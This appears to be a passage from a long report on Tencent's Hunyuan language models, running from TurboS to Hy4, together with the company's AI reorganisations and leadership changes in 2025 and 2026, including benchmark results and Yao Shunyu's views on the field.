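The main change in TurboS is how it handles long texts. Most language models use attention, which compares each token with every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Mamba, a newer method, keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the computation only doubles. TurboS has 57 Mamba layers and seven attention layers. Tencent called it the first large Mamba-based model in commercial use and said it ran 1.8 times as fast as its predecessor, Hunyuan-Turbo.

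The researchers acknowledged that a summary cannot hold everything, and early versions of the model tended to repeat themselves in long answers. They found that storing the summary with more precise numbers stopped the repetition and shortened the model's answers to difficult mathematics and programming problems by 35 to 45 percent.

TurboS also answers easy questions directly and works through hard ones step by step. To train this behavior, the researchers first had a model answer problems briefly. When it failed, Tencent's slower reasoning model, Hunyuan T1, continued from the mistake until it reached the right result. The researchers used the whole sequence, including the failed attempts, as training material. In a later stage, they gave shorter answers a higher reward when several were equally correct. On a mixed set of 6,000 questions, TurboS wrote about 1,200 tokens per answer, roughly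 half as many as R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek.

On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, TurboS scored 1356. *Hunyuan-TurboS* puts it in the top seven. This is correct under the site's rules, which let models with similar scores share a rank, but eight models had higher scores, including DeepSeek's V3-0324. R1 was one point behind TurboS, well within the margin of error.

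V3-0324 also did better across the report's 23 benchmarks, averaging 80.2 against 77.9 for TurboS. On short factual questions in Chinese, which bear on Jiang's concern about invented answers, TurboS got 69.6 percent right and V3-0324 got 73.6 percent. If anything, the comparison favors TurboS, because it can reason at length before answering and the researchers chose rivals that do not. None of the 23 benchmarks measures safety, although the report describes safety training with nearly 1,000 categories of risk and a team that tried to provoke harmful answers.

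Hunyuan had expanded beyond language models by this time. KrASIA's *Tencent doubles down on agentic AI with latest Hunyuan updates* lists new models for images, speech and 3D objects in May 2025, and reports that developers had downloaded the 3D model more than 1.6 million times.

Tencent has since replaced both Hunyuan-Large and Hunyuan-TurboS. In April 2026 it released Hy3 Preview, which has 295 billion parameters and uses 21 billion of them at a time, according to Caixin Global's *Tech Brief April 24* (2026).

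### DeepSeek and the division of spring 2025

DeepSeek's success was awkward for Tencent because a much smaller company had built a better language model and let anyone use it. Caixin Global's *Tencent Restructures AI Unit* (2025) reports that in February 2025 Tencent began testing DeepSeek's R1 in the search function of Weixin, the Chinese version of WeChat. Tencent presented TurboS as faster than R1 that same month, according to Reuters' *Tencent expands AI push with open-source 3D generation tools*. Tencent said its policy was to develop its own core technology while also adopting the best open models. This was sensible for its products, but Hunyuan now had to compete with outside models for a place in Tencent's own apps.

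On 29 April Tencent announced a Large Language Model Department and a Multimodal Model Department. Shenzhen Daily's *Tencent restructures AI unit* (2025) adds that two other departments received new tasks. The Data Platform Department would manage the data for large models, and the Machine Learning Platform Department would provide a common system for training and running them. Jiang had built his career on this kind of work.

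Shenzhen Daily did not name a head for either new department. Bo Liefeng later headed the multimodal department, according to Wu and Li (2026) in *Tencent Is Reshaping Hunyuan’s Multimodal AI Team, Source Says*.

The stated purpose was to explore new techniques in both fields and keep improving the underlying models, according to *腾讯再调内部AI架构* (Huang, 2026), an article in China's National Business Daily. The reasons reported at the time did not include DeepSeek. Its rise probably made the change more urgent, but Tencent also faced pressure from Alibaba. In February, Alibaba had promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years, and it released its Qwen3 model on the same day Tencent announced the new departments.

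Critics said, with some justification, that Tencent had scattered its people and computing power among too many teams. Even after the change, four departments worked on Hunyuan, the AI Lab remained separate, and the cloud business had its own laboratory, Youtu. DeepSeek had shown that a small company could do better by concentrating on one line of models.

Tencent responded by reorganising. Before the April announcement, it had already brought together four AI products, including Yuanbao and its web browser. According to the business school IMD, the chief executive said the company had rearranged its AI teams to develop products quickly and do deeper research on models. The new departments gave language and multimodal research clearer places in the organisation, but also separated them at a time when the strongest models increasingly handled text, images and sound together.

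Tencent reorganised again in December 2025, this time to consolidate resources, according to Pandaily's *Tencent Steps Up Core AI Push* (2025). In July 2026 it merged the two departments to help their staff work together more efficiently. The company seems to have accepted much of the criticism, whatever it said in public.

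## The transfer to Yao Shunyu and the closing of the AI Lab, 2025 to 2026

Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent in September 2025, according to an article on iFeng, and Tencent made him chief AI scientist that December, when he was 27. Unlike Jiang Jie, who had come to Hunyuan from data systems, Yao came from research on agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions as well as write text.

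His best-known method, ReAct, has a model alternate between reasoning in words and taking actions, such as looking something up, and read each result before continuing. He described its origins to Dowson Tong, the head of Tencent's cloud business, at a company conference in June 2026. Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* is a translated transcript of their conversation. One night in July 2022, Yao connected a Google language model to Wikipedia using code he had written by hand, and it answered a question over several steps. He also worked on SWE-bench, a test of whether models can fix real software problems, and on OpenAI's agents Operator and Deep Research.

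In the December reorganisation, Yao became chief AI scientist, reporting to Tencent's president, Martin Lau (some English reposts call him Liu Chiping, the Mandarin form of his name). Yao also became head of the Large Language Model Department and a new AI infrastructure department, and in those jobs he reported to Lu Shan, the president of TEG. Jiang lost responsibility for the language model but stayed in charge of data, including the new data departments.

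### The notice of 20 March 2026

Three months later Tencent dissolved the AI Lab in an internal notice. Caixin's *Tencent Folds AI Lab Into Hunyuan Team in Major AI Overhaul* (2026) reports that some staff moved to the Hunyuan team under Yao and that Tencent kept only the lab's centre for working with universities. GMT8 Press' *Tencent revokes AI Lab* (2026) adds that other staff went to that centre. Searches found no figure for how many people moved or left. The head of the multimodal department was to report to Lu Shan, so Yao did not yet control Tencent's image and video models.

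The notice also ended Jiang's time as director of the lab. The Heart of Machines' *Tencent AI Lab revoked, some personnel merged into mixed elements* (2026) dates his appointment to a reorganisation in June 2024, when he replaced Zhang Zhengyou. This is the only date found for the handover, and it fits the rest of the record.

Reports of the notice disagree about what else changed for Jiang. GMT8 Press and The Heart of Machines report that his other duties stayed the same. But Caixin's Chinese headline that day called him the head of large models and said Yao was taking over his work. A later press report said he had handed over Hunyuan completely.

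Both versions can be true. Yao had taken over the language model in December, and the March notice took the lab away from Jiang and placed the multimodal department directly under Lu Shan. Jiang's "other duties" then no longer included building models. He was still a vice president, with posts in TEG and the Corporate Development Group, and he had the data departments. Searches found no later announcement about him, so at the end of 2026 he was probably still a vice president responsible for data, with no part in leading Hunyuan.

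### Whether to keep a separate laboratory

Yao has not publicly defended the closure, but he made a good argument for the kind of organisation that replaced the lab. He told Tong that a translation product used to need translation data and a Go program needed Go data, but a coding agent today also needs to converse, search, reason and follow instructions, and practice at one of these skills improves the others. If he is right, separate groups for vision, speech and language waste effort by building their own systems. Yao also called algorithms, which are most of what a research lab produces, the relatively simple part of building a large model, compared with getting the data and infrastructure right.

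Tencent also had a financial reason to concentrate its AI work. Its capital spending was 79.2 billion yuan in 2025, compared with 126 billion at Alibaba in the year to March 2026, according to a KrASIA article translated from the Chinese outlet 36Kr. These totals include much besides AI, but Yao was asking Tencent's executives for more computing power at the time, and a separate lab would have competed for it.

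Searches found no named person who publicly opposed the closure. The best arguments against it come from statements by Tencent's own AI leaders. Yao Xing, who founded the lab, said in 2017 that methods based on rules of thumb would hit a limit and that the company needed theory. Yao Shunyu told Tong that China does too little frontier research and Tencent must set aside resources for exploratory work even when the outcome is uncertain.

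The lab's projects outside chatbots also included protein structure prediction, drug development and the game-playing programs, according to The Heart of Machines. It is hard to see who in a language model department would continue them.

The case for closing the lab is therefore strong for language and vision but much weaker for biology. Yao's department has a group for frontier research, but it shares a boss and processors with the team preparing the next release, and the release will probably take priority when resources are short.

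### The merger of 23 July 2026

The language and multimodal model departments remained separate until 23 July, when Tencent announced that it was merging them into a Foundation Model Department under Yao. Unlike the March notice, this announcement was public. Tencent said it wanted to develop models more efficiently and hoped to find out how capable a model that handles every kind of input could become. National Business Daily pointed out that Yao was now in charge of text, images, video, speech and 3D. Caixin saw the merger as part of an effort to correct the impression that Tencent had fallen behind in multimodal AI.

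That impression had some basis. Wu and Li note that Tencent's latest video generator, from November 2025, could not produce matching sound and pictures in one step and did not solve the problem of matching lip movements to speech. Alibaba, ByteDance and Kling AI all made progress on synchronised sound during 2026. Wu and Li write that Tencent had released no new multimodal model since November 2025, but they overlook a model for building 3D worlds that came out in April 2026. Users had downloaded it more than three million times by July, according to iFeng.

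Most of the people who had led multimodal work left or lost influence around the time of the merger:

- **Hu Han**, who oversaw research on understanding images and video, reportedly resigned in July. KrASIA's article gives no reason from Hu but describes a shift of resources away from this field. A multimodal researcher there says that recognition is already more than 85 percent accurate, and that the harder task of working out what a video means depends on better reasoning by the language model. A product manager for Yuanbao added that nobody will pay for image recognition when so much of it is free.
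- **Zhong Zhao**, who was in charge of the algorithms for generating images and video, left in July.
- **Bo Liefeng**, the head of the multimodal department, lost that post when the department disappeared. A source close to Tencent told Wu and Li in August that his role would probably change. Searches found no announcement of what he does now.

Tian Yonglong, who had worked with Yao at OpenAI, joined in early July and first took over vision-language research, Hu's field. By 9 September he headed all multimodal work and reported to Yao, according to The Paper, a Shanghai news site, and TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026). Both accounts rely on press reporting, as Tencent does not seem to have announced the appointment. Searches found no further change in Hunyuan's leadership by early December 2026.

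### Yao's views

Yao set out his view of the field in "The Second Half", a 2025 blog essay, and summarised it for Tong. For decades, researchers mainly looked for methods. The method behind AlphaGo worked for Go and similar board games, and a translation model could only translate. Researchers now pre-train a model on large amounts of text, then train it further on particular skills (post-training), an approach Yao called a "universal hammer". Because it works on almost anything, he thinks finding problems worth solving has become harder than solving them.

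This was also one of his reasons for choosing Tencent, which has many products and therefore many problems. He put even more weight on context, meaning the information a model has about a user's situation. As models get better at turning complicated inputs into useful outputs, a company's advantage depends increasingly on having the inputs. Tencent is unusually well placed to have them because it runs WeChat. But much of that context is people's private messages and companies' internal documents, and Yao did not discuss with Tong what users would have to agree to.

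His objection to leaderboards, the public rankings of models by test score, follows from the same view. He said developers in China like to game them, and that it is easy to fit a model too closely to the tests. Test questions tend to be long, precise and asked once, while real users type a vague sentence or two and then ask follow-up questions. Yao still thinks benchmarks have some value, but he prefers tests built from actual use. He releases early "preview" versions of models partly to find faults that benchmarks miss.

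This requires help from the product teams, whose interests differ from the researchers'. Before Hunyuan's new model was ready, Yao sent some of his strongest post-training engineers to improve Yuanbao. Many engineers did not understand the decision, and he had to work hard to explain it. He told Tong that the move convinced the product team that the model developers cared about its product, which helped when Yuanbao later adopted the Hy3 preview.

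Tong also asked Yao whether Tencent was slow. Yao answered that AI is a long-term game and compared the present to the 1970s, when the personal computer was new. He expected many kinds of AI product to succeed, and considered detours normal for a company doing something for the first time. He named multimodal AI and embodied AI among the remaining opportunities, according to *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’* (Deng, 2026).

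Yao did not deny that Tencent had been slow, and he seems to have been less patient inside the company. A Hunyuan researcher told 36Kr that Yao was keener to speed up than Tencent's senior managers, according to KrASIA's translation. In late May, about a month before the full release of Hy3, a faulty batch of data damaged the model's performance. Yao had praised Tencent to Tong as a company that runs on trust, but according to a person familiar with the matter, he told the team that anyone who let the data problem happen again would be out.

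Yao has said little about the risks of AI. He cited people in Silicon Valley who fear that everyone will be unemployed in a year or two as an example of short-term thinking, but did not say what he expected to happen to jobs. He also recalled that his doctoral thesis listed "safe and robust deployment" of agents among four directions for future work, and said he felt fortunate to be working on all four. Searches found no fuller statement from him about any particular danger.

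### Hy3

Hy3 was Yao's first major model at Tencent. A preview came out in April 2026 and the full version on 6 July. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 295 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active for each token. It is about half the size of Hunyuan-TurboS, the flagship of early 2025. Yao told Tong that his team had completely rebuilt the infrastructure for pre-training and reinforcement learning and made large changes to the data and the tests.

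Tencent said the full version was 20 to 30 percent better than the preview at coding and agent tasks and could match models two to five times its size. KrASIA, also relying on Tencent's benchmarks, rates it close to midsize models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Tencent also said that use in the first week was more than 68 times that of Hy2, the previous model. This shows demand but suggests that few people had been using Hy2. Caixin reports that the surge in use strained Tencent's computing capacity.

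Outside test results are scarce. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the April preview 41.9 on its Intelligence Index, according to Dataconomy's *Hy3-preview (Reasoning)* (2026). The preview scored 92.7 percent on Tau2, which simulates customer service, but only 34.1 percent on a set of difficult command-line tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Hy3*, the firm's page on the full version, gives no index score. It lists the model's price at about a third of the median for comparable models. Users waited a median of 47.8 seconds for an answer to begin, compared with 19.6 seconds for open models of similar size.

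### Hy4

A preview of Hy4 followed on 28 August, with 770 billion parameters, 49 billion of them active (Tencent, 2026). It accepts more than a million tokens at once, four times as many as Hy3. The files to download grew from 598 gigabytes to 1.56 terabytes, as the developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Hy4 Preview*.

The design has moved a long way from Hunyuan-Large, the model of 2024. Hunyuan-Large had 16 specialised experts and used one at a time. Tencent's *Hy4 Preview*, the model's technical page, lists 256 specialised experts, of which each token uses eight, plus one shared expert. The calculation that worked for Hunyuan-Large gives their size, if E is the number of parameters in an expert and R the number in the parts that every token uses anyway, both in billions:

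- All 257 experts together: R + 257E = 770
- The nine experts that a token uses: R + 9E = 49

Subtracting gives 248E = 721, so each expert has about 2.9 billion parameters, down from 22.5 billion in Hunyuan-Large. The rest of the model has about 23 billion. The model now uses 6 percent of its parameters for each token, down from 13 percent, and can combine its small experts in far more ways.

Hy4 handles long texts with a technique from DeepSeek. A small component quickly scores the earlier tokens and selects the 2,048 most relevant, and the main attention mechanism processes only those. That is about 0.2 percent of a million-token text.

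The Hunyuan team explained the choice in a question session on Reddit on 21 November, which National Business Daily covered. The team had long hesitated between two ways of saving memory. In the first, which Hunyuan-Large used, groups of attention heads share stored data. The second compresses the data, which gives better answers for the same memory but needs much more computation. Selecting tokens first removed enough of that computation to make compression the better option.

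Tencent had 163 in-house experts rate the preview's answers to 203 engineering tasks in a blind comparison with other models. Hy4 won 46.8 percent of the comparisons with GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and lost 40.4 percent. Against Moonshot's Kimi K3, it won 51.2 percent and lost 40.9 percent.

These leads are small, at 95 wins to 82 losses and 104 to 83, and could easily be due to chance. Tencent had also built training data around the work of its own engineers and other specialists, so the tasks probably suited Hy4 better than its rivals. The result is good evidence that Hy4 is about as useful to Tencent's engineers as the other two models, but only weak evidence that it is better.

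The full version came out on 4 November. It was the first in the series to understand images, and it can also operate a computer, according to Dotson (2026) in *Tencent releases Hy4, a powerful frontier AI model*. Tencent (2026) ranked it among the world's leading open models and promised to publish its weights within days. The company also promised system cards focused on cybersecurity and biological safety. System cards describe how a developer tested a model and what risks it found.

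Searches found no outside score for Hy4, and the team's choice of benchmarks makes comparison harder. Users on Reddit complained that it had not published results on common benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond. The team replied that models now score too high on these tests for the results to be informative, and that it preferred newer ones such as Agents' Last Exam, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026). The reply is fair for GPQA Diamond, on which the Hy4 preview's page lists a score of 92.3, compared with 42.4 for Hunyuan-Large less than two years earlier. But a developer that chooses which results to publish can still omit the tests its model does badly on, whether or not it trains for leaderboards.

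The team warned on the Hy4 preview's page that the model reasoned for too long and checked its own work too much. In November, the team named overthinking as the hardest behaviour to correct in post-training. It used reinforcement learning to train a smaller version, Hy4 flash, to reason more briefly. The team also wanted to improve creative writing and readability, and said it was putting a lot of effort into reinforcement learning and model safety.

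One user asked why Hy4 had stopped at about 700 billion parameters while competitors were moving towards three or even five trillion. The team answered that Hy3 and Hy4 had shown that smaller models can beat larger ones and cost less, but said the next model would be much bigger. Asked whether Hunyuan could catch up with the best models despite a limited supply of advanced chips, the team said it was getting the most out of the hardware it had.

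In moving from Hy3 to Hy4, the team ran fewer detailed experiments on individual design choices than it would have liked, and one member recalled being very nervous when training began. The run went unexpectedly well, and the same member compared it to staking everything on one bet and winning.
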